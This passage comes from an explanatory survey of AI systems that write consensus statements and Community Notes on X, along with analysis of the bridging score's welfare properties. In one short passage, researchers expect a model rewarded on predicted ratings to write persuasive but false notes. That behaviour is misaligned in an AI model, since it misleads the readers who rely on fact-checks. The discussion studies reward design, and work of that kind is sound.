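The members also rank several of the system's statements themselves. Each member then privately writes a criticism of the winning statement. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the members rank those. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64–68% of the time.

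They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then compare statements from a version of the system that received them with statements from one that didn't. The groups still preferred the statements from the version that received their criticisms.

### Results against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time and endorsed the machine's more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted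 for length.

This is a real but small advantage over amateurs. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had a few minutes to write, and neither they nor the machine had a critique round. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing, which are the qualities most relevant to bridging. The researchers consider this advantage less important than the machine's speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds.

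### Effects on division and on minority views

People's own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points over a session. In the first set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

A comparison group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement didn't change, so reading other people's views isn't enough to explain the effect. In an exploratory analysis, groups moved closer together by a similar amount when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect doesn't appear to be specific to AI.

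To test whether the Habermas Machine produced this agreement by pressuring the minority to give in, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. It seems that the first statement tended to lean toward the majority, and that the revision moved partway toward the minority after they objected.

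The members' opinions nevertheless shifted toward the majority overall, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%. A statement can give a minority more than its share of the text and still help persuade some of its members to change sides. Whether this is a success depends on why they changed their minds, which the study didn't establish.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine issues over three weeks. The statements were about as popular as before, and agreement rose by a similar amount. On five of the nine issues, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts, but the analysis was exploratory. A system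 that shifts opinion in the same direction across many separate groups would need closer checking before a government used it.

### Disputes over what endorsement proves

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with human participants, so the main results still depend on DeepMind's own studies. Most published critics accept the results but dispute what they mean.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined". People may endorse a statement because they reasoned their way to common ground, or because the model found wording that was acceptable to everyone, and rankings can't distinguish the two. Flechtner would instead measure whether a discussion gives people a shared understanding of how reasons bear on policies, even if they still disagree about what to do. The proposed measure is the Deliberative Reason Index,

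DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |r_reasons − r_policies|.

For each pair of people, r_reasons is the correlation between their ratings of relevant considerations, and r_policies is the correlation between their rankings of policies. The index is high when pairs agree on policies about as much as they agree on considerations, so two opponents can raise it without either conceding.

This is a sound objection to treating endorsement as proof of good deliberation, and calculating the index before and after a session would be a practical way to test it. Flechtner's own experiments are less relevant to the Habermas Machine, which takes its opinions from people and has people judge the results. The experiments involved 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, which started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies.

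Other critics object to aiming for consensus at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organized around reaching consensus, and Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting rule already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a CACM post, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and reply that people may endorse a statement without agreeing with all of it, because they accept it as a fair record of where they differ.

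Tessler and colleagues tested groups of about five people and warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce bland statements. The drafting step may also neglect minorities. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had several language models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than those of other people. Those models weren't trained to win endorsement, but the finding matters for any system in which people vote on drafts written by a model, because they can choose only from the drafts it produces.

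Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Participants could check the result at each stage. But a view held by three people at every table could be left out of all 100 statements and never reach the second stage.

Some later systems change who takes part or what the model is rewarded for. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf, noting that AI saves time for the mediator but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. Flechtner's findings about AI agents are much more relevant to that design. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reused opinions from a UK deliberation experiment to train a consensus writer that keeps to the majority's position when someone tries to manipulate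 it. That aim is defensible but different from bridging.

### Scoring a statement word by word

In both DeepMind systems, the model writes whole drafts before anything checks whether they are fair to each member. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while the text is being written. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Blair and Larson represent each participant by a policy, which is a language model prompted with that person's opinion. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and a high probability means that the token fits what the person might say. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives participant i's score for a complete statement X:

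P_i(X) = π_i(x₁) × π_i(x₂ | x₁) × π_i(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Their first method produces a lottery over statements. It gives each statement a probability p(X), chosen to maximize the Nash welfare of the participants' expected scores:

∏_i [Σ_X p(X) × P_i(X)].

Suppose three of five people value statement A at 1 and statement B at 0, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. The Nash lottery, which maximizes the product of the five people's expected values, picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Maximizing the average would pick A every time. If there is also a compromise statement worth at least 0.6 to everyone, the Nash lottery picks it every time.

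Maximizing Nash welfare guarantees that the lottery is in the "core". Any set of people is entitled to control a share of the probability proportional to its size, so two people out of five control 40%. A lottery is in the core if no set of people could use their share to make at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. This protects minorities, but differently from bridging. When there is no good compromise, the lottery gives each side's preferred statement a chance of being drawn, and the other side may completely reject the statement drawn.

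The number of possible statements also makes the calculation difficult. Blair and Larson tested the guarantee with simulated participants and 81 possible statements, each four tokens long with three choices per token. The Nash lottery met the guarantee however polarized the participants were, while the rule that maximized total welfare failed badly as polarization grew. But even with only two choices per token, a 50-token statement has about a quadrillion versions. Treating several tokens as one block makes the calculation feasible, but then the guarantee covers only the statements that remain. Blair and Larson prove that the loss in Nash welfare has no upper limit, because the blocks may leave out the statements that everyone values.

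Their second method searches for the single statement with the highest score for the worst-off participant, which is a maximin rule over participants. One version, beam search, keeps the four best partial statements at each step and extends them. Another looks four tokens ahead before choosing the next one, so it can include a contentious phrase if a qualification soon after makes the phrase acceptable.

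Blair and Larson compared these searches with other methods on three issues from the Habermas Machine data, using the perplexity of the worst-off participant. Perplexity is lower when that participant's policy assigns the text a higher probability. A perplexity of 2.87 means a typical probability of about 35% per token, and 15.69 means about 6%.

| Method | Average perplexity of the worst-off participant |
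|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking ahead four tokens | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

These figures show that the search is good at finding text with low perplexity, but they are poor evidence that people would prefer the text, because the search minimizes perplexity. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the new statements and simulated the participants, which puts text from Chinchilla at a disadvantage. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the policies' scores correlated positively with the people's own ratings, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as still somewhat low.

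The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the welfare function. "Best of four" and beam search used the same maximin measure, but the perplexity of "best of four" was more than twice as high, so the improvement came from searching more possible texts. This suggests another reason for the null result in 2022, since a welfare function can only rank the drafts it is given.

### Choosing the model's rules by agreement

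Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project used group-aware consensus to choose the rules for training a model, rather than to choose its answers. Participants approved general rules, which the model then applied to questions the participants never saw.

This takes much less work than asking a group to rate every answer, and it gives the public a say in how the model behaves with everyone. Anthropic reported that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on language and mathematics. Those tests didn't measure whether the opinion groups approved of its answers.

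OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and concluded that they shared several assumptions they rarely discussed. Moats and Ganguly recommend trying other forms of participation, perhaps organized outside the technology industry.

People also agree on rules more easily than on answers. Both sides of the abortion debate can support a rule that an AI should be fair and respect human life, while expecting the rule to lead to different answers. A developer who wants outputs that both sides approve of would still have to show them the outputs.

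## Language models rewarded by Community Notes ratings

DeepMind's systems learned from a few thousand paid participants. Community Notes has far more data, with more than a hundred million ratings from volunteers, and its formula estimates each regular rater's viewpoint. X publishes the ratings and the code, so a developer can train a model to predict which notes people on opposing sides will find helpful, then use those predictions to choose or improve what a language model writes. X now uses the ratings this way too, and its own AI accounts wrote about half of the notes it displayed in June 2026.

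### The 2025 proposal

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The group included members of X's Community Notes team. They argue that people trust the feature because of who judges the notes, not who drafts them. They also proposed training the models on people's ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work in four steps:

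1. A language model drafts a note for a post.
2. A reward model predicts how raters with different viewpoints would rate the draft.
3. The system combines the predicted ratings to estimate the note's intercept, which is its score in X's formula.
4. Training makes the language model more likely to write drafts with a high expected intercept.

This reward model has to learn who disagrees with whom, because the intercept depends on it, whereas an ordinary reward model treats disagreement as noise. It predicts individual ratings and a separate rule combines them, so a developer could change the mix of raters without retraining it.

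Li and colleagues didn't test the proposal, and they expected problems. A model that only maximized the predicted score would drift toward one inoffensive style, so they suggested also rewarding novelty. The model might also learn to write persuasive but false notes. Language models could easily produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) later used the same name for training on citations, which reflect how well a research community receives a paper but not whether opposing sides agree about it.

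### Supernotes picks the best of 100 drafts

Several of the same researchers had already built the prediction step in *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They started from posts that had several proposed notes but none that qualified for display. One note might have a good source and another a fact the first left out, so they had GPT-4o-mini merge different subsets of the notes into 100 drafts per post.

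To choose among the drafts, the researchers trained a neural network on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings. Given the text of a post and a note, plus a rater's leniency and viewpoint factor, it predicts how likely that rater is to choose each of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful". On ratings held back for testing, its AUC was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

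For each draft, the system picks a random jury from all Community Notes raters and draws a rating for each juror from the predicted probabilities. Always taking the likeliest rating would inflate the scores. If every juror had a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, the whole jury would approve it. The system then holds the jurors' own numbers fixed and finds the note intercept i and note factor g that minimize

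Σ_u (r_u − μ − i_u − i − f_u × g)²,

where r_u is juror u's simulated rating. The draft with the highest i wins, provided that it is neutral, avoids speculation, fits the length limit and adds no new links.

De and colleagues tested the system on 100 posts with 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. When the researchers ran the ratings through X's formula, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24.

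This result probably overstates how well the system would do on a typical post, because the researchers included only posts where their own model predicted that the Supernote would score higher than the existing notes and pass X's threshold of 0.40. The Supernotes' average score was still below that threshold, perhaps because each one had only about five ratings and the formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

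Supernotes also benefit from combining several people's work. In a follow-up with 20 people, participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft from the same model 61.5% of the time, so the predicted ratings do help to pick better notes. But the researchers used the ratings only to select among drafts, as in DeepMind's 2022 system, and did not train GPT-4o-mini on them.

### X opens note writing to AI

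X announced its AI Note Writer program on July 1, 2025 (The Week, 2025). Outside developers can connect software that proposes notes, and people rate those notes under the same rules as any others. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program works. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

A new AI writer must first pass a test on its 50 most recent notes. Nearly all of the links have to work, and almost none of the notes can be abusive. Enough of the notes must also score well on ClaimOpinion, a small model that X trained on past ratings and outcomes to predict whether a note addresses a post's claims without adding opinion. AI writers can work only on posts for which users have requested a note or done something similar, such as asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Of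 the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 later published notes for rating.

A bad draft note can spread even if raters never approve it for display on X. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never qualified for display, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it for a post he later deleted.

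X also uses feedback to revise individual notes through its Collaborative Notes feature, the subject of *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). A language model drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system updates it. This can improve the note without changing the model.

### A field study of 1,614 AI notes

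Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. They gave the models instructions but didn't train them on ratings, though they used ClaimOpinion as a final filter. The study therefore indicates how well a general model does without training on community feedback.

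The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. Li and Bakker analyzed 108,169 ratings of the two sets of notes from 42,521 raters and sorted the raters by viewpoint factor.

| Raters | AI notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes: average share of "helpful" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Center | 89.6% | 76.8% |
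| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better with all three groups, but the advantage was smaller on the right. Li and Bakker also fitted a curve to the individual ratings. For a rater with viewpoint factor f, where negative values are on the left, the estimated advantage of an AI note on the scale from 0 to 1 is

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

The advantage over human notes is 0.104 at the center and 0.100 at a factor of −0.5, but only 0.013 at 0.5. The curve falls below zero beyond about 0.55 on the right, so the most right-leaning raters would prefer human notes. On the left, it reaches zero at about −1. The exact crossing points depend on the shape of the curve, but the general pattern is consistent with a score that estimates how a rater with no lean would react.

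Even so, X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of the gap. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's formula penalizes notes with few ratings. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. Good notes may attract more ratings, which would skew that comparison, but AI and human notes written within an hour of each other also did about equally well.

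To compare scores more fairly, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. They then ran X's formula on those ratings. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the threshold of 0.40. With only about eight ratings per note, few notes of either kind reached the threshold.

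Other comparisons also suggest a small advantage or none. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note higher in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also compared X's scores for AI and human notes on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, or 46.4% if every post counted equally. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%, though the AI notes' later start still affects these scores. Overall, the AI notes seem to have been about as good as human notes at winning approval across viewpoints, and perhaps slightly better.

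Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources and less often called them argumentative. They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had fact-checked a joke or an opinion.

Data from the whole platform show a much larger advantage for AI, but probably in large part because AI writers work on posts where users have already asked for a note. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X also displayed 18% of the human notes.

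### The Community Writer

X's own system, the Community Writer, uses past ratings at almost every stage. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe the main steps:

1. The Notable Post Model predicts whether a post will end up with a displayed note, based on its content, author and engagement. The system works on the most promising posts first and skips many of the others.
2. Two language models research the post and write up to three drafts each. One is a standard version of Grok with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data. ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft.
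3. Several filters check the drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok, predicts whether X will display the note. A second filter looks for mistakes that sank the system's recent notes, and a third checks sources against screenshots.
4. Once a note is up for rating, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints. It deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

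In June 2026 the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which X displayed about 3,600. The system's notes made up 41% of the notes proposed that month and 52% of those displayed, but received 22% of the ratings. That low share of ratings is an achievement because volunteers' time is scarce.

The Community Writer also works quickly. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some people may instead have skipped posts that already had a note.

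Outside observers had known that AI wrote many of the displayed notes, but not that X ran the accounts that wrote most of them. In May 2026, the news site Indicator attributed half of X's Community Notes to eight bots. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts using the Community Writer wrote 55% of displayed notes in September. About 9% of their notes succeed, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific human writers.

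DiResta attributes the accounts' dominance largely to access and scale, since X can use Grok and search its own posts for free while outsiders have to pay. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer gets its posts through the same public interface as everyone else and follows the same quotas. Both points can be true, because X and outsiders can follow the same rules but face different costs. People still decide which notes appear, but X now writes a large share of the notes they rate.

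### What X has published about the training

The Community Writer's code is open source. The release includes the prompts for both writers and all the filters, and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. X also publishes the training code for ClaimOpinion. Outsiders can therefore study how the system picks posts and when it deletes a note.

X has disclosed much less about how it trained the model that writes the notes. Miller and colleagues say that CN Grok's training used information about what people had previously found helpful, to improve its research, judgment and presentation. They don't specify the data, the reward or the training method. CN Grok could be the first large-scale use of the 2025 proposal, or it could have learned in a simpler way, such as by imitating notes that X had displayed. Miller and colleagues name the outcome that the Helpfulness Rejector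 predicts, but they don't say how they trained it.

They also don't report whether the extra training worked. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit the standard Grok's note alongside CN Grok's if both passed the filters. X could use those pairs to compare the two models, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The Community Writer's success could come mostly from choosing posts well and discarding weak drafts. Outsiders would struggle to find out by training a similar model, because X prohibits using its interfaces or content to train foundation or frontier models.

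### Rewarding display instead of the score

The 2025 proposal would reward a note's expected intercept, and Supernotes ranks drafts by it. CN Grok's reward is unknown, but the models around it predict whether X will display a note, which depends on the intercept reaching a threshold. A note that passes the other checks counts as a success with an intercept of 0.41 but not with 0.39, and an intercept of 0.70 counts no more than 0.41.

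Rewarding display instead of the intercept itself changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a developer can predict a note's intercept with a typical error of 0.10, and the note passes the other checks. Raising the predicted intercept from 0.35 to 0.45 increases the chance of display from 31% to 69%. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 adds only about 2 percentage points, as does raising it from 0.10 to 0.20. If the reward were the intercept, all three improvements would earn the same amount. Rewarding display therefore gives little incentive to turn a note that most people accept into one that nearly everyone values, although the extra margin would help the note survive later ratings.

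A threshold can also favor drafts whose intercepts are harder to predict. Suppose one draft has a predicted intercept of 0.36 with a typical error of 0.02, and another has 0.30 with an error of 0.20. The first has the higher expected intercept but only a 2% chance of reaching the 0.40 threshold, while the second has a 31% chance. When notes are already likely to pass, the threshold favors the more predictable draft instead.

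X's quotas make success at the threshold even more valuable. Each AI writer has a hit rate,

(notes rated Helpful − notes rated Not Helpful) / all notes,

which X calculates over recent notes. The main version leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. At those limits, doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% raises the daily number of Helpful notes, minus Not Helpful ones, from 5 to 100.

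The quotas discourage spam and save raters' time, but they also discourage writers from attempting difficult posts. A writer with a hit rate of 20% will, on average, lower it by submitting a note with a 15% chance of success, even if nobody else has written one for that post. Deleting a failing note helps protect the rate. The note still counts in the total, but deleting it avoids a Not Helpful verdict, which would also reduce the numerator.

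Whether a note is displayed also depends on more than its text. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed, so a system can raise its success rate by choosing posts that many people see and where raters are likely to agree. The Notable Post Model keeps only 17% of the posts in the largest feed of flagged posts. This saves a great deal of work, but it also discards about a quarter of the posts in that feed that received a displayed note from a human writer.

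A model trained to predict whether a note will be displayed would probably learn to avoid highly partisan posts. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a viral claim that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none qualified for display. If a better-worded note had raised the intercept from 0.10 to 0.30, a reward based on the score would have credited the improvement, but a reward based on display would not.

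## Whether the Community Notes score is utilitarian, maximin or Nash

Anyone who trains a model on the Community Notes score also adopts its welfare function. In the simplest case, the note intercept is the plain average of the two sides' approval rates, so the score is utilitarian over groups rather than maximin or Nash, despite its emphasis on agreement across viewpoints. One-sided notes stay hidden because X sets a high threshold and adds other checks.

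No one appears to have published an analysis of whether the Community Notes score is utilitarian, maximin or Nash, so the derivation and worked examples below are new. They start from the line-fitting account by Selvam and colleagues, in which a note's score is the height of the fitted line at a viewpoint of zero.

### Reading the line at zero

Suppose a note's raters form two groups, one at viewpoint −x and one at +y, whose average ratings are L and R on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). Assume for now that every rater is equally lenient, that the raters' factors are fixed, and that there are no penalties. Fixing the factors is a fair approximation for people who have rated many notes, since one more rating barely changes their factors.

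The best-fitting line passes exactly through the two groups' averages, however many people each group contains. Its height at zero is

(yL + xR) / (x + y).

The note intercept is this height minus a constant for the raters' general leniency. If the two groups are equally far from zero, the height is (L + R)/2 regardless of group size.

The partisan answer from the earlier comparison, with approval rates of 0.95 and 0.15, therefore ties with the bland one, at 0.55 and 0.55. Maximin and Nash scores would both put the bland answer well ahead. Economists often require a welfare function to rise when a better-off party transfers something to a worse-off one, a condition called the Pigou–Dalton principle. Blair and colleagues include a version of it in one of their theorems. The intercept doesn't satisfy it, because lowering the higher approval rate by 0.1 and raising the lower one by 0.1 doesn't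 change the average.

The same reasoning works for raters scattered anywhere along the scale. Without penalties, the line's height at zero is a weighted sum of the ratings. If N raters have an average factor of m and a variance of s², the weight on a rating from someone at factor f is

(1/N) × [1 − m(f − m)/s²].

When the raters' factors average zero, every rating gets the same weight and the score is the average over raters. When most raters are on one side, ratings from the other side count for more. The weights depend only on the raters' factors, not on how satisfied each side is. A product (Nash) or a minimum (maximin) gives the less satisfied side more weight, and no sum with fixed weights can reproduce that.

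The two sides have equal weight only if they are equally far from zero. If one group is at −0.8 and the other at +0.2, the group nearer zero has 80% of the weight. A note that the nearer group rates at 0.85 and the farther group at 0.40 gets 0.76, while a note with those ratings reversed gets 0.49. As a welfare function, the score favors moderates, though X's team would defend the weighting as good estimation, since ratings from people near the center are better evidence of what a rater with no lean would think.

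### Why one-sided notes still fail

A high average is hard to reach with one side's support alone, because no rating can exceed 1. If the two sides' average must be at least T, the less satisfied side's rating must be at least 2T − 1. Selvam and colleagues put the average global intercept and the average rater intercept at 0.17 each, so for typical raters the publication threshold of 0.40 corresponds to an average rating of 0.74. Even if everyone on one side rates a note 1, the other side's average must be at least 0.48. If X had required an average rating of only 0.50, one side could have gotten a note published that the other side unanimously rejected.

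X's limit of ±0.5 on a note's own factor, the slope of the line, restricts inequality more directly. Under this limit, the average ratings of groups at −x and +x must differ by less than x. This adds almost nothing to the threshold for groups at ±0.5, but for groups at ±0.3 the gap must be under 0.3, which raises the minimum for the less satisfied side to about 0.59.

The requirement of at least four "helpful" ratings from each side resembles maximin, because enthusiasm on one side can't make up for a shortage on the other. But it only sets a minimum number of approvals, so a side with 40 raters could meet it with an approval rate of 10%. Laprevotte describes the minimum as applying to helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones. If X calculates that difference separately for each side, approvers must outnumber disapprovers on both, which protects each side much more strongly.

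The average still seems to decide most cases. In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the base model to X's public data and compared notes that X had published with notes it had rated Not Helpful. In 99.3% of pairs, the published note had the higher intercept. The notes' factors distinguished the two groups no better than chance. The intercept's figure fell to 88.0% when published notes were compared with all others, probably because many well-liked notes lack ratings or fail another check.

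Developers who use the intercept as a reward may leave these protections out. The derivation above applies exactly to Supernotes, whose version of the intercept has no penalties. When the two sides are equally placed, raising the friendlier side's approval from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the reward as much as raising the other side's from 0.15 to 0.25. Training on the intercept would therefore not favor the second improvement, and the model would probably learn to make whichever one was easier. Rewarding display restores the threshold and checks, but has the drawbacks of a pass-or-fail reward.

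### What the penalties change

X's penalties on the intercept and the factor make group sizes matter again. Laprevotte's figures imply that for a single note they are about 8.97 times the square of its intercept and 1.79 times the square of its factor. For groups at −x and +x with n₁ and n₂ ratings, the ratio of the two groups' weights becomes

n₁(2x²n₂ + 1.79) : n₂(2x²n₁ + 1.79).

With many ratings on both sides, the 1.79 hardly matters and the groups count about equally. As one side's ratings become scarce, the other side's weight grows. The table shows the weights for a note with 100 ratings from typical raters at ±0.5. If a side's weight is 0.46, raising its average rating by 0.10 raises the intercept by 0.046.

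| Ratings from each side | Weight of larger side | Weight of smaller side | Lowest average from the smaller side that reaches 0.40 if the larger side is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any split, no penalties | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 96 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.43 | none | cannot reach it |

A side that supplies 90% of the ratings has only about 57% of the total weight, so the score is still much closer to an average over groups than to an average over people. If everyone on that side approved, an average over people would be at least 0.90, enough to pass even if all ten people on the other side objected.

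The total weight also falls as the split becomes more lopsided, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The smaller side has to approve more strongly when it has fewer raters, because a few ratings do little to establish the slope of the line. It is reasonable to require this evidence, but doing so is not the same as giving a minority a veto.

The penalties alone wouldn't guarantee much support from the smaller side. If 98 people on one side and two on the other all rated a note helpful, its intercept would be about 0.402, just enough to pass, but the rule requiring four helpful ratings from each side would stop the note.

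### How disapproval can raise the score

If all the raters are on one side, approval can lower the score and disapproval can raise it, which violates monotonicity. This can happen because the score is the fitted line's height at zero, which is an extrapolation when all the raters are on one side of zero.

Suppose a note's only raters are at −0.5 and −1, with average ratings of P and Q. Without penalties, the line's height at zero is

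2P − Q.

If both groups give the note 0.7, the height is 0.7. If the group at −1 lowers its rating to 0.3, the height rises to 1.1, which is more than anyone could give. This happens because the model fits a line that rises toward the right and extends it to the center, where nobody has rated the note.

Selvam and colleagues derive the general condition. If existing raters have an average factor of m and a variance of s², then a "not helpful" rating from a newcomer at factor f leaves the note with a higher intercept than a "helpful" one would whenever

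s² < m(f − m) − a small term for the penalty.

The newcomer must be on the same side as the existing raters and farther out, and the existing raters must be tightly clustered. The researchers say disapproval is rarely the best way to raise a score, and call the property "arguably undesirable".

Under X's actual penalties, an unhelpful rating can still raise a note's intercept more than a helpful one from the same person. Suppose 20 typical raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful, giving it an intercept of 0.245. A helpful rating from someone at −1 raises the intercept to 0.250, but an unhelpful one raises it to 0.279. This note couldn't appear anyway, since nobody on the other side has rated it. A note with 40 approving raters at −0.5 and four at +0.5 can meet the minimum for each side, and its intercept is 0.446. A helpful rating from someone at −1 raises it to 0.447 and an unhelpful one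 to 0.461, so the effect is small but still has the wrong sign.

The model's inference has some merit. If moderates on the left like a note and people on the far left dislike it, people on the right may well like it too. But this is a guess about people who haven't rated the note, and X counts it the same as actual approval.

Laprevotte identifies a milder failure that comes from averaging. A note with k ratings passes if the support left after accounting for raters' leniency and viewpoint adds up to at least 0.40 × (k + 8.97), so each new rating raises the required total by 0.40. A "somewhat helpful" rating from a typical rater with no lean adds only 0.16, so it can push a note that barely qualifies below the threshold, even though it shows more approval than the rater usually gives. A lower rating would have hurt the note more, which isn't true of the first failure.

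### A rule with stated guarantees

In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte observes that no one has formally characterized what bridging-based ranking guarantees. Blair and colleagues' theorems partly do so for scores built from approval votes, but they don't cover the Community Notes model. Laprevotte proposes keeping the model's estimates of the raters and replacing the threshold with a comparison to past decisions.

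The rule describes each note by four numbers for each side: the strength of support (H), the strength of opposition (U), the number of ratings (N), and the number of ratings from people far from the center (F). Support and opposition measure how far each rating is above or below that rater's usual level, with a cap so that no one person counts too much. Note a dominates note b if, on both sides,

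H(a) ≥ H(b), U(a) ≤ U(b), N(a) ≥ N(b) and F(a) ≥ F(b).

The rule publishes a note that dominates at least five notes X has already published, as long as no note X rated Not Helpful dominates it. The note's total support must also reach a minimum, equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and the note must still pass if the strongest possible opposing rating is added to either side.

Laprevotte proves several guarantees, assuming that the estimates of the raters and the set of past decisions stay fixed:

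- **Dominance coherence:** if the rule accepts a note, it accepts every note that dominates it.
- **Support-addition monotonicity:** a new rating above the rater's usual level can't reverse an acceptance.
- **Two-sided history monotonicity:** adding a published note to the history can only lead the rule to accept more notes, and adding a rejected one can only lead it to accept fewer.
- **Opposition margin:** a note that passes the test with m hypothetical opposing ratings will still meet the other conditions after any m real ratings.

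The second guarantee rules out both ways in which approval can hurt a note, but monotonicity also requires that disapproval not help it. An opposing rating also adds to N, and sometimes to F. If a note falls short of a precedent only in its number of ratings, a mildly unfavorable rating could get it published.

The rule compares a note's support with a precedent's on each side separately and never trades one side's support against the other's, so it isn't an average, a product or a minimum. A note with more support than a precedent on the left but less on the right doesn't dominate that precedent. But X chose the precedents largely by their intercepts, so any trade-offs in those choices carry over to the rule.

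Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670. It published 75.4% of the notes X had published, plus 35,945 that X had not. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

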